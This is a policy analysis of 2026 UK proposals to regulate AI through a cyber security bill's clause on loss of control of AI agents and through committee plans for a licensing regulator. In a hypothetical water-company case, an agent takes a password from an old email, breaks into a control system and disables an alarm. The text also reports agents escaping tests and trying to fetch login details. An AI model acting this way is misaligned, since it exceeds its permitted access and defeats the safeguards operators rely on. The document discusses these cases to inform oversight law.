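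The bill therefore adds large data centres, companies that manage electricity flows to smart appliances, and larger companies that run other organisations' IT. Regulators could also designate "critical suppliers", whose failure could seriously affect the economy or society.

The bill leaves out much of the economy. Murray said that companies such as Marks & Spencer and Jaguar Land Rover, which had both suffered costly attacks, should look after their own security. Government departments would follow equivalent standards without a legal duty. Sir Oliver Dowden, a former Conservative deputy prime minister, warned him that ministers tend to talk about cyber security until another issue takes their attention, and that a legal duty would force them to keep thinking about it. Ten months later hackers attacked the Department for Work and Pensions, which the bill would not have covered.

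A regulated company would have to report a serious incident within 24 hours and send a fuller report within 72. The duty would apply even if the service kept running, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). As introduced, the bill allowed fines of up to £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever was greater, for the most serious breaches.

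### How the clause was added

In February 2026 Ben Spencer, of the opposition Conservatives, made the first attempt to write AI failures into the bill. He proposed that incident reports should state whether a self-directing AI system had failed in a way new to the industry concerned. TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15* (2026) shows that his amendment included failures caught in time.

The government took up the subject after AI agents broke out of tests that summer. On 12 October, Narayan told MPs that ministers were considering how the bill could deal with "AI cyber and loss of control risks" (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). He mentioned reporting near misses, reducing the risk from AI across organisations and learning from incidents.

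A week later the government tabled its clause, and the Lords agreed to it on 26 October. The clause allows later regulations to give ministers powers and duties when a compromise of a system may be due to "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that ministers would consult industry on the regulations.

The regulations would have to settle most of what a company would want to know, including what investigators could inspect, which systems they could test and what would happen to anyone who obstructed them. Regulations that create such powers normally need a vote in both Houses, so peers and MPs were approving an outline of the scheme and would have to judge the details later.

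MPs considered the Lords' changes on 24 November and sent their own amendments back to the Lords, which planned to consider them on 7 December. The bill was therefore not yet law in early December. ADS Group's *Updating the UK's cyber security regulations* explains that the Act will come into force in phases. Twelve regulators will apply it.

In the November debate, the Labour MP Chi Onwurah asked for an example of what the clause would cover. The minister said he might have to write to her, according to *Cyber security*, an opinion article by Miller, HelmGuard's technology chief. Her question was basic, unlike the technical ones ministers often offer to answer in writing, and the government had tabled the clause five weeks earlier.

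### An agent at a water company

Suppose an invented company, Aldmere Water, uses an agent built on Fenwick's model Heron to update its pumping software. The agent needs a password that nobody has given it. It finds one in an old email, gets into the control system and switches off an alarm that is slowing it down, but the water supply is not interrupted.

Aldmere would probably have to report this, because the agent compromised the security of an important system. Ministers could then use whatever powers the regulations gave them to investigate. They might ask for the agent's records or test the agent on a copy of the control system.

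If the control system rejects the password, nothing has been compromised, so Aldmere could keep quiet. Miller describes a similar case at his own company, where an agent tried to fetch login details from live systems and the defences stopped it. Under the bill, he writes, a company would report such a near miss "voluntarily, if at all". Near misses were the first example Narayan gave on 12 October, but the clause as agreed seems to do little about them.

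Miller also objects that a company cannot lose oversight it never had. If Aldmere had never monitored the agent, its lawyers might argue that the clause did not apply. The argument looks weak, because the clause also covers loss of control, and an agent that breaks into a system to finish its task is arguably out of control whether or not anyone is monitoring it. The regulations should still remove the doubt, because otherwise companies could use their failure to monitor an agent as a defence.

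### Whether it reaches AI developers

Five days after the government tabled the clause, Smith (2026) claimed in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that it would let ministers regulate AI companies anywhere in the world and give them very broad discretion to inspect those companies and test their platforms. The government reportedly says in its factsheet that the clause covers only operators of regulated services and does not create a general framework for AI.

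Smith is right that the bill can apply to foreign companies. Travers Smith's *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* explains that the companies the bill adds to the rules are covered if they provide a relevant service in Britain, wherever they are established. But building a frontier model isn't a relevant service. On the central point, the government's description is closer to the bill, which regulates services that people in Britain depend on and leaves out the development of AI models.

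A developer could still come under the rules because of something else it does:

| What Fenwick does | Its position under the bill |
|---|---|
| Runs a large data centre in Britain | Regulated as a data centre |
| Rents out cloud computing in Britain | Regulated as a digital service, if large enough |
| Sells Heron directly to Aldmere | Regulated only if a regulator designates it a critical supplier |
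| Sells Heron to a firm that builds Aldmere's agent | Probably beyond the power to designate suppliers |
| Trains Heron in Texas, or publishes its weights | Not regulated for doing so |

The fourth row depends on how directly a supplier must serve the essential service. Lord Arbuthnot and Lord Clement-Jones tabled an amendment in the Lords to cover companies that supply a service "through one or more intermediaries". They said in the explanatory note that it would let regulators look beyond immediate contractual suppliers, which implies that the bill did not already allow this. Many businesses buy AI through another company's software, so the gap matters more for Fenwick than for a firm that delivers chlorine.

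Designation would also have a limited effect. Ministers planned to set critical suppliers' duties in secondary legislation, and one complaint in written evidence published by UK Parliament was that suppliers would face designation "without corresponding baseline duties". Murray described the planned duties as duties about cyber security. Fenwick might have to stop criminals from breaking into the service that Aldmere relied on, but it would not have to ask permission to release the next version of Heron or show that Heron could not help someone make a biological weapon.

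Regulations under the AI clause might still make Smith's warning better founded. After an incident at Aldmere, investigators would want Fenwick's records too, because Aldmere could not explain why Heron had behaved as it did. If ministers took power to demand those records, a developer in San Francisco could have to answer to a British investigation. That would extend the reach of British law, although the process would still begin with an incident at a regulated service.

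### How it differs from a safety case

Like health and safety law, the duty in the 2018 rules sets a goal. It applies before anything goes wrong, so Aldmere should already be thinking about what its agent might do. But Aldmere doesn't have to persuade a regulator before it switches the agent on, and the new clause adds only an investigation afterwards. An offshore operator would have to wait for acceptance before making a material change.

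Guidance from the National Cyber Security Centre comes closer to a safety case. It advises organisations to decide, before they deploy an agent, who approves its access, who monitors it and who can stop it. An agent is not ready if they cannot "understand, monitor or contain" its actions, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. A regulator could fairly easily make this a condition of deployment, but for now a company can ignore the guidance without breaking the law.

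The bill also puts the main duties on Aldmere, whereas under HSE's usual principle they would fall first on Fenwick, because it created at least part of the risk. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute anticipated this before the clause appeared, telling ITPro that incident reporting might apply only to the "victims".

Victims are often badly placed to report incidents. TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister* reports that OpenAI notified more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Some of them may not have known until OpenAI told them. A reporting duty on the developer would have secured those warnings, whereas victims could have reported only what they had noticed.

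Still, the clause would provide an official investigator who does not depend on the developer's goodwill, which was missing in the summer of 2026. If ministers used it well, they would learn how agents fail in hospitals and power networks, and could write better rules for them. Lord Cullen's inquiry did this for oil platforms, but it also examined whether the law itself had failed, and the clause gives nobody that job.

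Some MPs wanted a stronger power in the same bill. Computer Weekly reports that Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed letting ministers shut down data centres if an AI system posed a "catastrophic risk" to lives, essential services or national security. The campaign group Control AI backed him. ITPro's *An AI kill switch only solves half the problem with national security* describes similar proposals in the Lords. The government did not endorse the idea. The power would resemble ONR's power to order a reactor to shut down, but without a prior licensing requirement, and it would be of little use against a model running abroad.

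### Whether a security framing chose the statute

One explanation is that ministers had come to see AI as a security problem, and so chose a cyber law instead of the health and safety law used to make the offshore regulations. AISI had put "security" in its name in 2025. Narayan called dependence on foreign technology "a question of national security" in October, and most of the measures he announced that month were defensive. In two pilot schemes, for example, officials had used AI to find and address 1,352 weaknesses in the software of 18 departments. His statement does not mention health and safety law.

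The dates fit this explanation poorly. The government announced the cyber bill seven months before it renamed AISI, and it intended to write a separate law for AI developers. UK Parliament's official record of the bill, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, shows that the Lords gave it a second reading on 14 July 2026, two days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems. Ministers who wanted to respond quickly had a suitable bill available, and the Lords would not finish amending it for another three months. Ministers would probably have used it however they described the problem.

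The cyber bill also had practical advantages over the 1974 Act. The Act deals with harm to people from work done in Britain, so it would fit badly if an agent run from California stole data or stopped a payment system without injuring anyone. The cyber bill covers disruption as well as injury, and it can apply to foreign companies that serve British customers.

Security law can also require permission in advance. Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, an investor must get the government's approval before taking a large stake in certain British AI companies, and a deal completed without it is void. In Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*, Lord Holmes describes government amendments to the cyber bill that could force companies to submit technology contracts to the Cabinet Office for clearance before signing. If ministers were prepared to check a contract in advance for security reasons,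 they could have justified checking a frontier model in the same way.

The framing probably had more influence on whom the bill regulates. Cyber law puts its duties on potential victims because the attackers are usually criminals or foreign states who will not obey a British regulator. That makes sense for the attack on Synnovis, but less so when the intruder is an AI agent built by a known company, sometimes one with an office in London. Ministers added agents to a law designed for anonymous attackers, which left most of the duties with the organisations that agents might harm, even though ministers could have identified and regulated the company responsible.

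## The 2026 proposals for an AI regulator and the government's reply

In the autumn of 2026 two parliamentary committees urged ministers to regulate AI developers directly, instead of leaving most duties with the organisations that use AI. The Joint Committee on Human Rights wanted some AI systems to require approval in advance. The Commons business committee wanted developers to back up their safety claims and a regulator to have the power to stop a release. The government preferred to seek an international agreement first.

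### Two private members' bills

Any MP or peer can introduce a bill, but few become law without government support. Lord Holmes, the Conservative who called the Lords debate in June, first introduced his Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill in November 2023. The Lords passed it in May 2024, but it lapsed because of the general election. He reintroduced it in March 2025.

The bill would create an AI Authority to find gaps between existing regulators and coordinate their work. Businesses that developed or used AI would have to appoint an officer responsible for its safe use and let accredited outsiders audit their systems. They would not need permission to release a model, so the Authority would be more like the central team that DSIT planned in 2023 than HSE.

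Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who chairs the human rights committee, proposed what Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like* calls the UK Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill. It would ban anyone from developing, deploying or operating superintelligent AI, and let the government monitor and restrict the "precursors" of such systems.

The bill defines superintelligence as a system capable of seriously damaging the security of the United Kingdom, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. Depending on how courts read "serious damage", that might include an existing model that was good enough at hacking. A developer whose model came close to meeting the definition would probably have to show that it lacked the banned abilities, which is the inability argument that researchers have already sketched for safety cases. If a model did meet the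 definition, the developer could not get permission for it by making a safety case.

The Commons listed the bill's second reading, the first debate on its general principles, for Friday 13 November. MPs usually reach only the first few private members' bills on such a day, and a single objection can block the rest. According to Mondaq, the bill was unlikely to get much further without government backing. It had not become law by early December.

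### Prior approval to protect human rights

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both Houses, published its report on 14 September after a 14-month inquiry. It had heard about AI that made sexualised fake images of women and girls, profiled prisoners in ways that disproportionately affected ethnic minorities, and flagged workers for disciplinary action without good reason. The committee objected that developers could pass legal liability to their customers, who were often less powerful and less able to spot the risks.

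Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI* sets out the main recommendations. Parliament should:

- ban some uses of AI, and ban the development of systems powerful enough to escape human control;
- require approval before anyone supplies or deploys a system that poses a high risk to human rights;
- make everyone in the supply chain take proportionate care to prevent harm;
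- create an independent body that can test systems, block their launch and order their withdrawal;
- give AISI a basis in law, and require developers of powerful models to submit new ones to it for testing.

The second recommendation describes a licensing law, but it is less clear whether that law would cover a frontier model such as Heron, built by the invented company Fenwick. A prison that wanted to use Heron to assess inmates would probably need approval for that use. Fenwick might also need approval to release Heron, depending on how Parliament defined a high risk to human rights. Most of the committee's examples concern discrimination, privacy and unfair decisions, but a model that could help someone kill thousands of people also threatens the right to life.

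Fenwick would in any case have to give Heron to AISI, and the new body could block Heron's launch if it found an unacceptable risk. That goes well beyond Labour's short bill of 2024, which reportedly would have guaranteed the tests but given officials no power to act on the results.

### Guardrails for growth

The business committee, chaired by Liam Byrne, focused on frontier models. It invited Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to an urgent hearing on 13 October and published its report on 18 November. According to SCL, a society for technology lawyers, developers told MPs that they would not release unsafe models. But the evidence showed that they used different safety thresholds and judged for themselves whether they had met them. Former employees said that commercial pressure, contracts and the risk of losing money could discourage staff from speaking up.

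The committee asked for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session of Parliament. Under its plan, ministers would decide which risks society should accept, AISI would supply the technical evidence, and a separate regulator would enforce the rules. AISI would then not have to approve safety arguments based on methods it had helped invent.

The regulator could pause risky training and testing, delay or prohibit deployment, and suspend a service whose risks the developer could not control. Powers over testing would have been relevant to the attack on Hugging Face, which began during a test. The committee also wanted developers to report near misses, which the new clause on AI agents does little to address.

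The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies ten gaps in Britain's safeguards, including the absence of "safety-proof evidence before release". Its summary and chapter headings do not mention safety cases, oil platforms or nuclear power stations. Even so, several of its demands closely match parts of the offshore regime:

| Offshore safety case law | Business committee | Human rights committee |
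|---|---|---|
| The operator must demonstrate safety | Developers of designated high-risk systems must substantiate their safety claims | Everyone in the supply chain must take care to prevent harm |
| An independent verifier checks critical parts | Independent evaluators get meaningful access | The new body and AISI test systems |
| Nothing may operate before acceptance | The regulator can delay or prohibit deployment | High-risk systems need prior approval |
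| A material change needs a revised case | A material change triggers reassessment | Duties apply throughout a system's life |
| The regulator can stop operations | Yes, including training and testing | Yes, by ordering withdrawal |
| Risk must be as low as reasonably practicable | Ministers set the acceptable limits | The risk must not be unacceptable |

Formal acceptance is the most important part missing from the business committee's plan. Suppose Fenwick submits its safety assessment in April and plans to launch Heron on 1 June, but the regulator is short of staff and has not finished reading it by then. An offshore operator would have to wait for acceptance. Under the committee's plan, the regulator would have only a power to prohibit, so it would have to issue an order before 1 June to stop the launch, perhaps without knowing whether the assessment was any good. A single clause in the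 bill requiring acceptance before launch would turn the plan into a licensing law.

The committee also asks developers to support their safety claims, which is a little less demanding than asking for one complete safety case. Fenwick might prove that its filters block most dangerous requests and that its weights are well protected without arguing that these precautions together make Heron safe enough. The danger on Piper Alpha came from a combination of faults, and a developer that proves each claim separately could miss such a combination.

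ALARP is missing too. A threshold defines which risks are intolerable, but if Heron falls just below it, Fenwick has no reason to reduce the risk further. Under ALARP, Fenwick would have to keep reducing the risk until the next precaution cost grossly more than it was worth. The committee separately favours a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, which might have the same effect. But the 1974 Act limits its general duties to what is reasonably practicable, and an absolute duty to prevent harm would be almost impossible to meet for a product with so many uses.

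The human rights committee's plan, which includes prior approval, is closer to a licence, while the business committee's plan, which includes substantiated safety claims, is closer to a safety case. Combining these two features would give Britain most of the offshore model.

### Objections to a single regulator

Dean Ball, who helped to draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, argues against licensing altogether. His main objection in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* is that frontier AI poses such varied risks that no single licensing body could understand them all. He also thinks licensing would concentrate too much power over a basic technology in one body, which AI companies and their opponents would both try to influence. He still wants developers' safety claims checked, with private organisations doing much of the work.

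The concern about power is serious because an official who could block Heron could also favour Fenwick's rivals. The business committee's plan reduces that danger by dividing the work between ministers, AISI, independent evaluators and the regulator. Ball's point about scope applies more strongly to the human rights committee's single body, which would deal with everything from prisoner profiling to superintelligence. A regulator limited to a few frontier developers would have a narrower job, but would still need to judge dangers in biology, hacking and several other fields.

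Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* reports that Britain's equality, data protection and communications regulators told the human rights committee in February 2026 that they preferred a coordinating body to one powerful AI regulator. They also said they lacked money more than legal powers. The equality commission's budget had stayed at £17.1 million since 2012, which its chair described as equivalent to a 35% cut.

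These regulators know their fields, but they would lose influence to a new body and gain from a bigger budget. They also acknowledged that they had no power to refuse an AI product before its release. More money might help them catch a biased recruitment tool, but it would not give them a say over Heron. Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour member of the committee, compared AI to medicines, which also do a great deal of good but which nobody would leave without a dedicated regulator.

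In *AI & Human Rights*, Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026) of the law firm Brabners note that an AI Act would take time to draft and could not deal with immediate risks, but that is an argument for starting sooner. They also point out that companies keep updating AI after its release, so there is no final version to approve. Britain's offshore safety regime already handles this problem by letting small changes go ahead and requiring a new decision for material ones.

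### Delay, cost and acting alone

An approval process could also make British customers wait for better models. If the abilities of frontier models double every four months, as AISI estimated in 2026, a company using a model three months behind the latest would have one about 60% as capable. The business committee's own figures suggest what such a lag might cost:

- The committee cites OECD estimates that AI could raise the growth of British labour productivity by 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year.
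- At the top of that range, each year would add about £38 billion to annual output. At the bottom it would add about £12 billion.
- If Britain ran permanently three months behind, it would lose a quarter of a year's gain, or roughly £3 billion to £9.5 billion a year.

This calculation is the most favourable to opponents because it assumes the whole gain depends on having the newest model. Many businesses still make little use of older models, and a regulator could do some of its work while the developer was still training and testing the new one. But even a small fraction of £9.5 billion would far exceed the cost of running a regulator.

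An ALARP calculation that values each death averted at about £2.4 million and uses a disproportion factor of 10 would justify a licensing law costing £9.5 billion a year only if it averted about 400 or more expected deaths a year. At £3 billion, the threshold would be about 125. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how many deaths such a law would avert, so neither supporters nor opponents can show whether it would pass this test.

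Companies sometimes delay products in Britain even without an AI law. OpenAI launched Sora, its video generator, in the United States in December 2024 but did not release it in Britain and the European Union until the following February. A licence might add to such delays, but an estimate of its effect should count only the delay it adds.

A law would also bring fewer benefits if Britain acted alone. The business committee accepts that firms in the United States and China, beyond the reach of British law, develop most frontier models. It worries particularly about cheap Chinese models with downloadable weights. British users could still download one from a foreign website if a British regulator refused to approve it. Opponents can therefore argue that Britain would face the full delay to lawful products but gain only part of the safety benefit.

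The largest American developers did not oppose regulation in principle. TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK* reports that OpenAI had called for mandatory national safety rules, with independent assessments and conditions under which development should slow or stop. In a November essay, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed that AI laws include risk assessments, testing, audits and independent evaluators. TechRadar also points out that rich companies can more easily afford expensive tests, which gives OpenAI a reason to support such tests. A company that wants one set of rules in Washington may also not want a second approval process in London.

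### Ministers' order of priorities

The government objected more to method and timing than to any particular proposal. In February 2026 the AI minister told the human rights committee, in evidence published by UK Parliament, that "static forms of regulation" might not suit the technology. This criticism is reasonable against a detailed rulebook but weak against goal-setting law.

By October, disagreement within the government seemed to be part of the difficulty. In *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, Breese (2026) described ministers as struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should cover. Labour had faced the same questions when it drafted its short bill in 2024.

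Ministers had two months to answer the human rights committee's 20 recommendations (Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*). The deadline was 14 November. Privacy International, the campaign group that published *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*, complained that it had passed "with no commitments". No AI bill had followed by early December.

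On 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, set out his own plans to the Liaison Committee. According to the transcript published by Byrne, his four principles were human control of AI, openness from developers, independent checks and benefit to the public. He suggested that independent experts might work inside AI companies.

Byrne told Burnham that the principles echoed his committee's report. The first three do, but the report paired them with a regulator and legal powers, while Burnham offered the principles as the start of an international conversation. Burnham said that leading AI companies, including Anthropic, had become worried enough to tell him that governments needed to intervene.

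The plan was to turn the principles into the "Manchester Compact", an agreement that leaders would reach at the G20 summit in Manchester. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* gives the date as 27–28 November 2027. AISI would publish proposed technical standards for governments to discuss before the G20 met in Miami and Britain took over the presidency. At home, Burnham would chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. The only new legislative change in the Prime Minister's Office statement was an amendment to the cyber security bill, committing the government to review whether the bill's rules should cover public services.

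On 2 December, Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that the government would pursue an international agreement before introducing dedicated AI legislation. The business committee had asked the government to pursue both together. It wanted ministers to publish their aims for the G20 within three months, but warned that seeking an agreement must not delay domestic safeguards.

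### Whether an international agreement should come first

There are some good arguments for Burnham's order. An agreement that included the United States would apply where companies train most frontier models, and a common set of tests would cost developers less than a different set in each country. It might also protect AISI's access to American models. Nation.Cymru's *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules* reports that Darren Jones, a former Labour Cabinet minister, gave that access as part of the reason ministers would want to stay aligned with Washington.

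The plan's obvious weakness is that the United States, the most important country, had already rejected something like it. LBC's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* reports that Donald Trump told a United Nations meeting in September that the United States "totally rejects" any global scheme to control AI. Hours later, Burnham offered Britain to the same meeting as an "honest broker" for a single set of global standards.

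Britain also passed up the chance to join more than 20 countries, including Germany, Canada and Ireland, in backing a Finnish-led declaration that called for compulsory tests of frontier models before release. Jones urged Burnham to sign it and then help negotiate terms with Washington. Without the United States or China, the declaration could not bind most frontier developers in their home countries, but signing it would have committed Britain to supporting a rule that Labour had promised in 2024.

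If ministers held back a bill until after the Manchester summit, it would probably not become law before late 2028, even if it passed fairly quickly. That would be more than four years after Labour's promise. If the summit failed, ministers would have to either legislate alone or justify a further delay.

In two of Britain's safety case industries, domestic law came before international rules. Parliament required licences for civil reactors in 1959, and governments adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which obliges its members to have a licensing system, in 1994. Britain's offshore safety case regulations date from 1992. When the European Union passed its directive on offshore safety in 2013, after the Deepwater Horizon disaster, Britain had two decades of experience to offer. In the chemical industry, by contrast, a European directive obliged ministers to act. The Manchester Compact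 could do the same for AI if it bound its members to legislate, but Burnham has so far proposed only principles.
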